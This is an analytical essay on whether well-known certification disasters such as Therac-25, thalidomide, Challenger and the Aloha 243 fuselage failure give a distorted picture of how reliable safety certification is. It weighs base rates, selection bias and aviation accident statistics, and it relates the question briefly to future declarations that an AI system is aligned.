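# Do famous certification failures misrepresent how reliable safety certification is?

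## What a safety certificate claims and how its failures are counted

Safety certification is a formal judgement by a regulator, auditor or rating body that a product meets a stated safety standard. The certifier may make this judgement before the product goes into use or while it is in use. Airliners, medicines, pacemakers and bonds all carry such judgements, and the people who rely on them mostly cannot check the products themselves.

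People disagree about how far to rely on safety certificates. Writers who urge caution tend to cite the same three disasters: the Therac-25 (a radiotherapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s), thalidomide (a sedative that caused severe birth defects) and the top grades that rating agencies gave to mortgage securities before the crash of 2008. Their critics point to the millions of flights that certified aircraft complete safely every year. Both sides cite true facts, but what those facts prove depends on what the certifier claimed in each case and on what counts as a failure. The same dispute bears on artificial intelligence, where a developer or a government may one day declare that a system reliably has the aims its makers intended.

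### Four kinds of certificate

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies the design of an aircraft separately from each machine built to it. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the manufacturer submits the design, test reports and calculations. Before issuing a type certificate, the FAA must find that the design meets the airworthiness rules, or provides equivalent safety where it does not, and that no feature makes the aircraft unsafe for its category. The certificate goes to the manufacturer, although passengers depend on it, and lasts until the holder surrenders it or the FAA suspends, revokes or ends it. *Watching the Watchmaker* (Downer, 2009) quotes an agency manager who told a 1990 conference that the FAA "does not and cannot serve as a guarantor of aviation safety". The FAA deputises manufacturers' own engineers to do much of the checking, and by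 1992 these deputies outnumbered its certification staff by 11 to 1.

A catastrophic failure condition is one that would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. US rules require every such condition to be "extremely improbable", which the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) explains as not expected to happen in the whole operating life of all aircraft of the type. Where engineers work with numbers, that means an average probability of about one in a billion per flight hour, the best-known number in safety certification. A thousand airliners flying 3,000 hours a year each would need more than three centuries to log a billion hours, far longer than any test programme.

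British regulators worked out the one-in-a-billion figure for Concorde. They put severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them, so they set a ceiling of one in ten million hours for all systems together. They then assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 ways for its systems to fail catastrophically and divided the ceiling equally among them, which gave each a limit of one in a billion hours. *Understanding ‘one in a billion’ in aircraft system safety assessments* (Vincent, 2021) starts from a different accident rate, four per million hours in the 1970s, but arrives at the same ceiling because regulators wanted to improve on that rate.

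So the one-in-a-billion target applies to each failure condition, not to the whole aircraft. A hundred conditions that each just met the target would together allow one catastrophe in ten million hours. Most accidents also have causes other than design or system failures. Downer cites a government count of major accidents between 1982 and 1991, in which investigators identified the cause of 120. Failures of the aircraft's design or systems caused 12.5% of those, and human error caused 71.7%. The FAA warns that its figures are not accident-rate goals. An applicant also can't rely on the calculation alone. If experience suggests that a failure can happen, a calculated probability of one in a billion does not satisfy the rule, and as a general principle the design has to survive the failure of any single part, however unlikely.

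Before approving a new drug, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must find it safe and effective for the uses on its label. Because every drug can do harm, the FDA's *Benefit-Risk Assessment for New Drug and Biological Products* (2023) treats a drug as safe when its benefits outweigh its risks. This judgement applies to the intended patients as a group, and an individual patient might weigh the benefits and risks differently. The agency accepts more risk when an illness has no other treatment, and less when a drug is a preventive medicine for healthy people. The FDA says some uncertainty at the time of approval is inevitable, for example about how often rare serious side effects occur. Approval has no fixed term, but the agency can later add warnings, require further studies or restrict how the drug reaches patients.

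Most of the medical devices that the FDA reviews before sale go through 510(k) clearance, which is less demanding than full premarket approval. The manufacturer has to show that the new device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market, its predicate. The Institute of Medicine's *The 510(k) Clearance Process* (2011) cites an official estimate that 31% of devices entered the US market this way in 2003–2007, against 1% through full premarket approval (most of the rest were exempt from review). The predicate may itself have been cleared by comparison with an older device, in a chain that runs back to 1976, and possibly nobody ever assessed the first device for safety. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Medtronic, Inc. v. Lohr* (1996), the FDA spent an average of 20 hours on a clearance and 1,200 on a full approval, based on figures from the 1980s. Under the Code of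 Federal Regulations' *Misbranding by reference to premarket notification* (2012), clearance does not denote official approval, and a company that implies otherwise is misbranding its product. A clearance stands until the manufacturer changes the device significantly, and the manufacturer largely decides which changes are significant.

Credit rating agencies such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's are private companies that grade bonds. A grade is the agency's opinion of how likely the borrower is to pay in full and on time. Investors use the grade, although the borrower usually pays for it. The agency normally keeps the grade under review for as long as the bond is outstanding, and can raise or lower it at any time. Even the top grade is not a promise of repayment. A few defaults among a great many top-rated bonds are compatible with accurate grading, so a single default seldom shows that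 the agency was wrong, though the default rate across many bonds of the same grade can.

### Three things a certificate can mean

A certificate can mean that the product met the rules, that the product is safe, or that its benefits outweigh its harms. The FAA makes the first two findings when it issues a type certificate. Drug approval depends on the balance of benefit and harm. Device clearance is almost entirely about meeting the rules, even though the FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* describes a cleared device as one shown to be "as safe and effective" as a legally marketed one. That comparison shows that the new device is safe and effective only if the older one is.

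The pacemaker lead in the Supreme Court case, the wire that carries the signal to the heart, is an example. The FDA cleared it in 1982 and told Medtronic that it was not endorsing the lead's safety. Lora Lohr received one of these leads in 1987. Her pacemaker failed in 1990, and she needed emergency surgery. Her doctor thought a defect in the lead had probably caused the failure. If the lead was equivalent to its predecessors, the clearance was correct, but Lohr could not have learned from it whether the lead would fail.

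The approval of the multiple sclerosis drug natalizumab (Tysabri) shows how the meanings can differ within a single case. The FDA approved it in November 2004 on one year of data and required the manufacturer to supply a second. The benefit looked large. Robert Temple (2014), a senior FDA official, put the reduction in the yearly relapse rate at about 68% compared with placebo. About 1,100 patients with the disease had taken the drug for a year or more. Slides by Katz, of the agency's neurology division, show that nobody had observed a case of progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy (PML), a viral brain infection that is usually fatal, before the drug was marketed. The first reports arrived within weeks of approval. The manufacturer withdrew the drug in February 2005, after three trial patients had developed PML, according to the FDA's *Natalizumab* (2006).

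Investigators re-examined people who had taken natalizumab in trials and found no further cases of PML, which put the risk at roughly 1 in 1,000, according to Science News' *Do Over*. A trial can easily miss a risk of that size. Even if each of those 1,100 patients had faced the full risk, there would have been about a one in three chance that none of them developed PML. The real chance of missing it was probably higher, because the first two multiple sclerosis patients with PML had taken the drug for more than two years.

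In June 2006 the FDA let natalizumab back on sale with restricted distribution, to be taken without other drugs for the disease and mainly by patients whom other treatments had not helped. California Healthline's *FDA Approves Restricted Return of Tysabri* reported that the head of the agency's drug centre defended the decision by saying the benefits outweighed the risks. But Science News had quoted a Stanford neurologist, Annette Langer-Gould, who thought that even a 1-in-1,000 risk seemed to outweigh the benefits.

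Whether the 2004 approval of natalizumab was wrong depends on what the approval is taken to claim. It followed the rules for accelerated approval, but anyone who took it to mean that the drug carried no grave danger was mistaken. The FDA later judged that the benefits outweighed the harms for a narrower group of patients, though at least one informed critic disagreed. A researcher who counts withdrawals will count natalizumab as a failure, while one who counts drugs that did more harm than good may well leave it out.

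### Two failure rates

A false assurance is a certificate or official statement of safety that was wrong on the day the certifier issued it, even if no one could have known. We can therefore use hindsight to decide whether a certificate was wrong, which is a separate question from whether the certifier was to blame.

There are two ways to turn false assurances into a rate, and people often confuse them. The false assurance rate is the share of all certificates issued that turn out to be wrong. The false-pass rate is the share of all unsafe products examined that get a certificate. Suppose a certifier examines 1,000 invented products, of which 20 are unsafe:

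| | Certified | Refused | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Safe products | 931 | 49 | 980 |
| Unsafe products | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 941 | 59 | 1,000 |

Ten of the 941 certificates are wrong, a false assurance rate of about 1.1%. The certifier also passed ten of the 20 unsafe products, a false-pass rate of 50%. A certified product bought at random is still very likely to be safe, because nearly all the products were safe to begin with.

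The two rates can even rank certifiers in opposite orders. Take a far stricter certifier, who passes only 5% of unsafe products, and give it a harder field in which 500 of 1,000 products are unsafe. It certifies 25 of those. If it also passes 95% of the safe ones, as the first certifier did, it issues 500 certificates in all, and 5% of them are wrong. By the false-pass rate it is ten times better than the first certifier, and by the false assurance rate it is nearly five times worse. (Bayes' rule gives the exact relation between the two rates, once one knows how common unsafe products are.)

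The false assurance rate is the easier of the two to study. Certifiers keep lists of the products they have certified, and some of the bad ones are discovered in use, which at least sets a minimum for the rate. Most refused products never reach the market, so nobody learns how many of them were dangerous.

### Flights, patients or certificates

Any measure of reliability needs a unit, such as flights, passengers, doses or certificates. Vincent notes that aviation statisticians variously report accidents per million flights, per million departures or per million flight hours. Those rates are fairly close to one another, but the rate per certificate differs much more. Suppose ten aircraft types have each made a million flights, and a design flaw in one type has caused two crashes. That is two accidents in ten million flights, but one wrong type certificate in ten. A passenger deciding whether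 to board wants the rate per flight, while someone deciding how much to trust the next new design wants the rate per certificate.

That person also has to choose a reference class, the set of past cases used to calculate a base rate (how often something happens across a whole class). For a newly cleared pacemaker lead, the class might be all medical devices, all cleared devices, or only earlier leads. The choice can change the estimate. The Institute of Medicine reports an internal FDA analysis in which devices whose makers had cited more than five predicates had a higher average rate of adverse-event reports. A base rate from all cleared devices would be too low for one of those devices. But a narrow class has fewer cases, and a rate based on a handful of them can be badly off by chance.

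People interpret the famous failures in roughly three ways. Some say the cases are a biased sample, picked because they failed, and that a fair count would show most certificates holding up. Others reply that a good overall record can hide a poor one on new or unusual products, which the failures reveal. Still others accept that fields such as aviation have an excellent record, but credit it more to long experience in use, with corrections after each accident, than to certifiers' judgement beforehand.

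## The view that famous failures are a biased sample

Critics accept the facts of the three famous cases but object to how the cases were selected. People know about the Therac-25, thalidomide and the mortgage ratings because they went badly wrong. People rarely write about a radiotherapy machine that worked for 20 years before it was scrapped. Collecting cases this way will produce a similar list whether certifiers are wrong once in a hundred times or once in ten thousand.

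Some arithmetic with invented numbers shows how little such a list can prove. Suppose certifiers issued 100,000 certificates over 50 years. If one in 10,000 was wrong, there would be about ten failures, and the chance of finding at least three would be more than 99%. If one in 100 was wrong, there would be about 1,000 failures, and the chance would be practically 100%. So someone who finds three disasters has shown that certification sometimes fails, which hardly anyone denies, but has learned almost nothing about which rate is true, even though one is a hundred times the other.

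No prominent writer on AI seems to have argued in full that the famous failures are a biased sample and that a declaration of alignment therefore deserves trust. The closest they come is using aviation and medicine as models. In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Markus Anderljung and colleagues discussed licences for developers of the most capable AI systems and noted that licensing is already common in air travel and drug manufacture. That is a reason to set up a certifier, but someone could accept it and still doubt the certifier's first few certificates.

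### Why failures come to mind

In *Availability* (1973), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman argued that people judge how common something is partly by how easily they can think of examples. In one experiment, they read out lists of names, each with 19 famous people of one sex and 20 less famous people of the other. They asked 99 people whether the list contained more men or more women, and 80 wrongly chose the sex with the famous names.

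Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues (1978), in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, asked Americans to estimate how many people die each year from each of 41 causes. On average, people thought accidents killed about as many as diseases, when diseases killed about 15 times as many. They also thought tornadoes killed more people than asthma, when asthma killed about 20 times as many. People generally overestimated rare causes and underestimated common ones. That pattern may have little to do with memory, since anyone who is unsure will tend to guess somewhere in the middle, but such guessing would not lead people to rank tornadoes above asthma.

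Newspapers probably contribute to this. Barbara Combs and Paul Slovic (1979) found that two American newspapers ran about three times as many articles on homicide as on all diseases together, although diseases killed almost 100 times as many people.

A dispute in November 2026 raised the same worry in aviation. The journalist James Fallows wrote in The New York Times Magazine that Americans should be alarmed about air safety. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US accidents, replied that the article "sensationalizes and politicizes tragedies", as Daleo (2026) reported in *NTSB Slams NYT Magazine Article On Aviation Safety*. Fallows had also called air safety a "miracle", so the dispute was mostly over whether recent accidents are a warning or exceptions. Years without a crash rarely lead to interviews, but when a ground stop halted flights across the country the day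 after the article appeared, Ryan, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Pilot and journalist says fault lines beginning to show*, interviewed Fallows about it on national radio.

### Choosing cases by their outcome

Scholars can make a similar mistake when they choose cases by their outcomes. The political scientist Barbara Geddes gave an example from research on economic growth in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (1990). Researchers had studied fast-growing countries such as South Korea, Taiwan and Brazil, noticed that their governments repressed trade unions, and concluded that repression helped growth. Geddes compared repression with growth across a much larger set of developing countries, including slow growers, many of which had also repressed unions, and the relationship practically vanished.

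Someone who reads only about certification failures can make the same error. Manufacturers' own engineers do much of the safety checking on airliners that have flown for decades without a fatal accident, but a reader who learns of this self-checking only from disasters may blame it for them. To find out whether self-checking makes a certificate less reliable, a researcher has to study certificates that held up as well as those that failed.

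### The aviation record

Critics of the famous cases lean most heavily on commercial aviation, where regulators certify every airliner design and researchers have counted the deaths for decades. (They also point out that regulators withdraw only a small share of the drugs they approve.) The longest series comes from Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT. They divide passenger deaths, from accidents and deliberate attacks, by the number of times a passenger boarded a flight. Barnett prefers this measure because it answers a simple question: how likely is someone with a boarding pass to die on the trip? MIT News' *Study* lists their worldwide results:

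| Period | Boardings per passenger death |
|---|---:|
| 1968–1977 | 350,000 |
| 1978–1987 | 750,000 |
| 1988–1997 | 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million |
| 2008–2017 | 7.9 million |
| 2018–2022 | 13.7 million |

The risk was 39 times lower at the end of the series than at the start. It fell from each period to the next, with the steepest drop, almost two-thirds, from 1998–2007 to 2008–2017. Flight Safety Foundation's *Steady Improvement* puts the latest drop at 42%. The series excludes Covid-19 deaths, but Barnett and Reig Torra separately link about 4,760 deaths worldwide to infections on aircraft.

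The world average combines countries with very different risks. Barnett and Reig Torra sort countries into three tiers by their safety records, which guarantees some gap between tiers, but the third tier is far behind the other two. In 2018–2022, the risk of death was about one in 80 million boardings in each of the top two tiers, while the third tier's risk was 36.5 times the top tier's. The figures for the top two tiers also depend on very few events. Of the 153 passengers who died in those tiers over the five years, 123 were on one China Eastern flight in 2022. Without that crash, the two tiers' combined risk would have been about a fifth as high.

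For a rate per flight, the usual source is the International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body. IATA counted eight fatal accidents in 38.7 million flights in 2025, against a five-year average of six. IATA's *2025 Full Year Accident Update* (2026) also has the totals for the two years before, from which the rates follow:

| Year | Fatal accidents | Flights (millions) | Fatal accidents per million flights | Deaths on board |
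|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2023 | 1 | 36.1 | 0.03 | 72 |
| 2024 | 7 | 37.9 | 0.18 | 244 |
| 2025 | 8 | 38.7 | 0.21 | 394 |
| Yearly average, 2021–2025 | 6 | 34.5 | 0.18 | 198 |

Both 2024 and 2025 were much worse than 2023, which was unusually safe. If fatal accidents happened at random at an average rate of six a year, about one year in four would have eight or more, and fewer than one in 50 would have one or none. The three years together had one fatal accident per seven million flights, better than the five-year average of one per 5.6 million and the 2012–2016 average of one per 3.5 million.

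Even the industry's own experts can confuse the rate for a single year with the five-year average. In his October speech, *WSOC 2026 Speech*, IATA's director of safety, Mark Searle (2026), gave the rate for 2025 as one fatal accident per 5.6 million flights. That is the five-year average, and the rate for 2025 alone was one per 4.8 million.

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, counted fewer fatal accidents in 2025 than in 2024, down from ten to four, while IATA's count rose from seven to eight. Much of this disagreement is probably because ICAO covers only scheduled flights, while IATA also includes charters and flights that reposition an aircraft. ICAO's count of deaths still rose, from 72 in 2023 (ICAO, 2025) to 296 in 2024 and 387 in 2025, when the Air India crash at Ahmedabad alone caused 260. The 2025 figure is roughly one death per 13 million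 passengers, close to Barnett and Reig Torra's risk for 2018–2022, although ICAO's deaths include people on the ground. The long improvement may have slowed, but two or three years are too few to tell.

Full-year figures for 2026 are not available yet. The year's fatal accidents include one in March at New York's LaGuardia airport, where a landing jet hit a fire truck and both pilots died, according to Flight Safety Australia.

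### Do audited airlines do better?

A low accident rate doesn't show that a certificate is informative. If uncertified airliners crashed just as rarely, passengers would learn nothing about their risk from the certificate. Nobody can compare certified and uncertified aircraft designs, because regulators do not let airlines carry passengers in uncertified types. But researchers can compare airlines, since some have passed a safety audit that others have not.

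IATA runs this audit, the IATA Operational Safety Audit, and its manual contains 916 standards. IATA's *Fact sheet safety audits* counts 449 airlines on the register in May 2026. Audited airlines do have fewer accidents per flight. IATA (2023) reported 1.40 accidents per million flights since 2005 for audited airlines and 3.49 for the rest. For 2021–2025, the rates are 0.92 and 2.40. These rates cover all accidents, including scraped tails and damage on the ground, and most of the accidents kill nobody.

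The gap varies by year and by the definition of an accident. AirlineRatings' *Understanding IOSA* gives the 2024 rates that IATA first published, 0.92 for audited airlines and 1.70 for the others. IATA has since changed its definition and updated its data. The revised rate for audited airlines is 1.09, and the rate for the others, calculated from the revised counts, is about 2.4.

The pattern is even less steady for deaths. IATA calculates a fatality risk, which weights each fatal accident by the share of people on board who died. In 2024 this was 0.00 per million flights for unaudited airlines and 0.06 for all airlines, so nearly all the risk that year was on audited airlines. In 2025 the unaudited figure rose to 0.45, against 0.17 for all airlines. Unaudited airlines operate only about a fifth of flights, so one or two crashes can change their rate sharply.

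The comparison can't demonstrate that the audit improves safety, because the two groups of airlines differ in other ways. IATA's fact sheet nevertheless says the audit is "demonstrated to improve safety performance". According to IATA's *About IOSA*, an airline has to pass the audit to join IATA. The audit is also the established standard for codeshares, in which one airline sells seats on another's flights. An airline with large international partners therefore has a strong commercial reason to take the audit, and may well have more money and stricter regulators. An airline that expects to fail can choose not to take it.

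Unaudited airlines also fly different aircraft, mostly turboprops, which are smaller propeller planes. In 2021–2025, turboprops had 3.70 accidents per million flights, compared with 0.98 for jets. That difference alone could produce the whole gap between audited and unaudited airlines.

One way to check is to compare airlines that fly the same kind of aircraft. IATA gives separate figures for its members, which have all passed the audit if they are eligible for it. Members' turboprops had 1.16 accidents per million flights in 2021–2025, far below the 3.70 for all turboprops, so the type of aircraft can't be the whole explanation. For jets the gap is much smaller, 0.78 for members against 0.98 for all airlines. (The figures for all airlines include the members, so non-members must have done somewhat worse than these comparisons suggest.)

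Location also affects accident rates but does not fully explain them. Among African airlines in 2025, IATA members had 1.60 accidents per million flights and non-members had 22.62. In Asia-Pacific, non-members had the lower rate, at 0.50 compared with 1.08 for members. Such rates are based on few accidents, with only seven in all of Africa.

How much the confounding matters depends on what someone wants to know. A passenger choosing between two airlines they know nothing else about can use the audit as a sign of safety, whatever the reason audited airlines have fewer accidents. But a government deciding whether to require the audit needs to know whether the audit itself makes airlines safer, because if safe airlines simply volunteer for it, forcing it on the others might achieve little. People who think certificates are mostly reliable need only the weaker claim that certified operators do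 better, and the evidence for that is fairly good.

Similar evidence exists for governments. ICAO audits how well each country oversees aviation safety. Flight Safety Foundation's *Partners and Programs* quotes an ICAO report that found a correlation between countries' audit scores and their accident rates. Richer countries can afford both more inspectors and better airports, so this comparison has the same weakness.

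### Studying success on purpose

Scholars who learn too much from failures can also study successes. In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, at the University of California, Berkeley, studied organisations that did dangerous work with very few disasters: US air traffic control, a Californian electricity company and the US Navy's nuclear-powered aircraft carriers. Roberts suggested identifying what the group called high reliability organisations by counting the times they could have failed catastrophically but didn't, which a list of disasters leaves out. An organisation qualifies if the count is in the tens of thousands.

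*The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987) describes life on aircraft carriers. Aircraft land about a minute apart on a moving deck, many of the crew are barely out of their teens, and much of the crew changes every year. The ship has a strict formal chain of command, but when work on the deck speeds up, decisions pass to whoever knows most about the problem, and even a junior sailor who spots a danger can stop a landing. Several people watch each landing so one can catch what another misses.

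This research is a good answer to anyone who concludes from famous disasters that dangerous technology can't be run safely. But the Berkeley group also chose its cases by outcome, studying successes rather than failures. Without failed carriers or control centres to compare them with, it could not show that these habits caused the safety. The habits also belonged to people catching mistakes in their daily work, which is quite different from an official judging a product in advance.

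Edward Constant, a historian of technology, made the broader point that most engineered things work most of the time. He was surely right, but this makes a good record weaker evidence that certifiers judge well. In the earlier example of 1,000 hypothetical products, a certifier who passed them all without examining them would have been right 98% of the time, compared with 98.9% for the one who examined them.

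### What else keeps flights safe

The aviation record measures much more than certification, since pilots, mechanics, weather forecasters and air traffic controllers all help to keep the accident rate down. Barnett credits technology (such as systems that warn pilots of a possible collision), extensive training and the work of safety agencies. The trade body IATA says in *People, Technology, and Standards Together will Drive Safety Improvements* that many of today's biggest problems come from applying existing standards inconsistently. Searle stressed in his speech that people must feel free to report their own errors. He recalled that reporting fell seriously after the Netherlands prosecuted air traffic controllers over an incident they had reported.

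The differences between countries support the same conclusion. Airlines in all three of Barnett and Reig Torra's tiers fly many of the same Boeing and Airbus models, so the quality of the type certificates can hardly explain a 36-fold difference in risk. Private flying also has a different safety record from commercial flying. The Brussels Times' *EU aviation deaths soar to 116 in 2025, mostly private flights* (2026) reports that 109 of the year's 116 deaths happened in non-commercial flying and four in commercial transport. Many private planes have type certificates too, although regulators hold light aircraft to less demanding standards.

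Even so, better flying probably can't account for the whole improvement. Downer cites a count of major accidents from 1982 to 1991 in which failures of design or systems caused about an eighth of those with a known cause. If every other kind of accident had disappeared and these had continued at the same rate, the risk would have fallen about eightfold. The risk per boarding actually fell about tenfold between 1988–1997 and 2018–2022, or about eighteenfold if we start from 1978–1987. Unless design failures caused a much smaller share of deaths than of accidents, they must have become rarer too. But we can't tell from the accident rate whether that happened because certifiers got better at judging new designs or because manufacturers fixed old ones after accidents.

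The rate per boarding is also a poor way to detect a bad certificate. The safest period in Barnett and Reig Torra's series, 2018–2022, includes both Boeing 737 MAX crashes.

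## The view that failures show what averages hide

People who cite the famous disasters can accept every figure in the aviation record and still object to relying on the average, because someone who knew only the rate per boarding would have had no warning that the Boeing 737 MAX's certificate was wrong.

### What a cited disaster can prove

NASA's reviewers judged the space shuttle Challenger fit to fly in January 1986, and it broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven astronauts. A writer who cites this failure may be making any of three claims. The first is a frequency claim, that false assurance is common. The second is a possibility claim, that false assurance can happen, even among competent people who mean well, but not that it is common. The third is a mechanism claim, that false assurance arises in a particular way, for example because engineers get used to a fault that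 has not yet caused an accident, so we should expect it wherever the same conditions hold.

A base rate can refute a frequency claim. If one certificate in 10,000 is wrong, false assurance is not common. But the same rate confirms the possibility claim and is only weak evidence about the mechanism claim. Suppose 1% of certifiers have a serious fault that makes a tenth of their certificates wrong. If all certifiers issue equal numbers, the fault adds only one wrong certificate per 1,000 overall. A researcher testing the mechanism claim would have to compare certifiers with and without the fault.

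Writers on AI who cite Challenger seem mostly to make possibility or mechanism claims. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) uses the disaster to show that accidents can occur "even with the best expertise and intentions", which no number of safe flights could refute. The paper also calls accidents inevitable, a stronger claim that one disaster can't support. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) makes a similar point about good intentions but blames a missing O-ring, one of the rubber-like seals in the shuttle's booster rockets. The seals were there but failed to seal. This mistake hardly matters for a possibility claim, since competent people launched an unsafe shuttle either way, but it would matter a great deal for a mechanism claim. An inspector can spot a missing seal, but NASA's engineers had seen damaged seals after earlier flights and decided the damage was acceptable.

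Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, make a mechanism claim. They study Challenger, the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 737 MAX crashes, and they describe four conditions behind such failures:

- pressure to deliver
- a habit of treating past success as proof of safety
- warnings that never reach the people who could act on them
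- regulators who have grown too close to the industry

They argue that AI companies now work under all four conditions. They state that their cases show how these conditions operate, "not how often they end in failure", but in their abstract they argue that AI developers are "predisposed to drift toward failure". That is a claim about likelihood, which three disasters can't establish.

So critics who cite millions of safe flights against these papers are mostly rebutting a claim that the papers don't make. Base rates can also favour caution. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official report on Challenger, the physicist Richard Feynman noted that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it nearer 1 in 100. He then cited a count showing that 121 of nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights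 had failed, or about 1 in 25. He thought that great care might bring a mature solid rocket below 1 failure in 100 flights, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. Anyone who had checked the base rate before the launch would have trusted the managers' estimate less.

### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow proposed the best-known mechanism in his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*, which grew out of a paper on Three Mile Island. He argued that two properties together make some systems prone to disaster, however well people run them. Interactive complexity means that parts affect one another in ways nobody expected and operators can't readily see or understand. Tight coupling means that the effects spread quickly and automatically, with little slack and little time to intervene.

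Downer (2010), in *Anatomy of a Disaster*, gives examples of systems that are either complex or tightly coupled, but not both. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since trouble in the sociology department will not quickly disrupt the physics department. An assembly line is simple but tightly coupled, because one stoppage halts the whole line. Perrow thought nuclear plants and large aircraft were both complex and tightly coupled.

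At Three Mile Island, moisture from a blocked filter tripped valves that controlled the flow of cold water to the cooling system. Backup valves should have taken over, but they were closed, and a tag hanging from a switch covered the light that would have alerted the operators. A relief valve then stuck open, and a misleading indicator hid the fault. (Downer says this valve failed to open, but Barkett and colleagues correctly say it stuck open.) Each fault was minor. A certifier can check that valves are reliable and have backups, but nobody can check every combination of small faults in a plant with millions of parts. If each of a billion independent combinations could cause a disaster and had a one-in-a-billion chance of occurring in a given year, the chance of a disaster that year would be about 63%.

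The Australian sociologist Andrew Hopkins, in *The limits of normal accident theory*, objected that the theory covers very few accidents, that its concepts are vague and that parts of it seem to be wrong. Perrow largely agreed that it covers few accidents, since he used "normal" to mean inevitable in complex, tightly coupled systems, rather than common. In *Getting to Catastrophe* (2012), he attributed Chernobyl, the Bhopal chemical leak, the Exxon Valdez oil spill and Fukushima to failures of management, which complexity and coupling made worse but did not cause.

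Perrow's own work also partly supports the complaint about vagueness. The abstract of his article *Fukushima and the Inevitability of Accidents* presents Fukushima as the kind of disaster that normal accidents produce, but in his 2012 essay he says it was not a normal accident. Even Three Mile Island is a disputed example, since the presidential commission on that accident blamed the regulator's and the industry's approach to safety.

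*Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?* raises the further difficulty that no accident-free record can rule out a normal accident in future. Safe flights therefore can't refute the theory, but for the same reason the theory can't be used to estimate how often certificates fail. Downer replies to Hopkins that a theory may be right about a small class of accidents and still be important. That seems fair, but it makes the theory better support for the claim that certificates can fail than for a general distrust of them.

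### When the tests share the mistake

Downer adds a second kind of unavoidable accident, which he calls an epistemic accident. It happens because engineers relied on a belief that was reasonable at the time but turned out to be false. If they designed both the product and its tests around that belief, the product can pass every test and still be unsafe.

His main example is Aloha Airlines flight 243, a Boeing 737 with 95 people on board. On 28 April 1988, it had just reached 24,000 feet on a short flight between Hawaiian islands when an 18-foot section of the upper fuselage tore away. The rush of air swept a flight attendant, Clarabelle Lansing, to her death, but the pilots landed the plane on Maui.

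Boeing's engineers had expected any tear to stay small. They had divided the fuselage skin into ten-inch squares, bordered by straps to deflect a spreading crack. The skin would then flap open around a single square, letting the air out safely and making the damage obvious. For extra safety, they allowed for cracks up to 40 inches long, because they thought the worst tear would come from a broken engine blade.

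To test these expectations, they drove two 15-inch blades through a pressurised section of fuselage. This made holes shorter than 40 inches, and the skin flapped open as predicted. They also pressurised and depressurised half a fuselage 150,000 times, twice the number planned for the aircraft's life, and found no major cracks. The Aloha aircraft had been through only 89,680 such cycles.

But its fuselage differed from the one in the laboratory. On early 737s the sheets of skin overlapped by about three inches, and workers joined them with glue and rivets. According to the FAA's *Boeing 737-200*, Boeing meant the glue to carry the load from cabin pressure, but the glue was difficult to apply, and some joints bonded badly or not at all. Salt water crept into the gaps and corroded the metal. The load shifted to the rivets, and tiny cracks formed around many neighbouring rivet holes. Inspectors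 could easily miss them. On flight 243 the cracks suddenly joined into one too long for the straps to contain.

The tests could not reveal this because they were based on the designers' beliefs. The engineers believed that fatigue depended mainly on the number of pressure cycles, so they put a new, well-glued fuselage through its cycles in a dry laboratory. They believed that an engine blade would make the largest hole, so they tested with blades. The same thinking shaped the inspection rules, and a special inspection programme for older aircraft left out the thin fuselage skin on the grounds that any serious damage would be obvious. The FAA now lists this assumption among those that proved wrong, and adds that tests and the fleet's history "had seemed to validate" it. *Demonstrating damage tolerance of composite airframes* likewise notes that the original design did not account for many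 small cracks forming together.

Tests of this kind justify less confidence than their number suggests. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 5% chance that the shared belief is false. If the product would pass the tests whether or not the belief is true, that chance is still 5% after it passes ten of them.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Aloha Airlines, Flight 243, Boeing 737-200, N73711* instead gives the probable cause as the airline's failure to detect the damage during maintenance. Operators had reported corrosion in these joints since 1970, and Boeing had redesigned the joint in 1972. In 1987, after cracks had appeared in service, Boeing recommended inspecting all such joints, but the FAA required inspections of only one pair, which did not include the joint that failed on flight 243. After the accident, a passenger reported having seen a crack in the fuselage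 while boarding.

So the accident was probably avoidable by 1988. Downer accepts that some readers will prefer a conventional explanation and says his argument would stand without Aloha. He also says that most accidents are not epistemic. But the NTSB's finding concerns whether the airline should have caught the damage later. The original approval still relied on a false belief about how the skin would tear, which the tests had appeared to confirm.

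Downer expects epistemic accidents to be more common in innovative designs, because engineers have less experience to check their beliefs against. He also expects them to recur until someone finds the mistaken belief. After a Comet, an early British jet airliner, broke up over the Mediterranean in January 1954, investigators could not at first work out why, and a second Comet broke up three months later. A normal accident, by contrast, depends on a coincidence of small faults that will probably never happen again in the same way.

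### The same faults in successful products

A mechanism found in failures may be just as common in successes that nobody has studied. This problem again comes from choosing cases by their outcome, and it is serious for Barkett and colleagues. They cite a review of 33 studies that found people growing used to unsafe practices in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail, and they take this as a sign that the danger is general. But if the habit also exists in industries with very good records, it can't be enough to cause a disaster by itself.

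Feynman examined the shuttle's main engines, which had worked perfectly on Challenger's last flight, and found that NASA had relaxed its standards for them too. The original rule allowed engineers to certify a part for a given running time only if two samples had each run twice as long without failing. NASA eventually set the limit for one set of turbine blades at 1,375 seconds, the running time at which inspectors had already found a crack. This suggests that the weakness in certification extended well beyond the boosters, but also that relaxed standards often do no visible harm.

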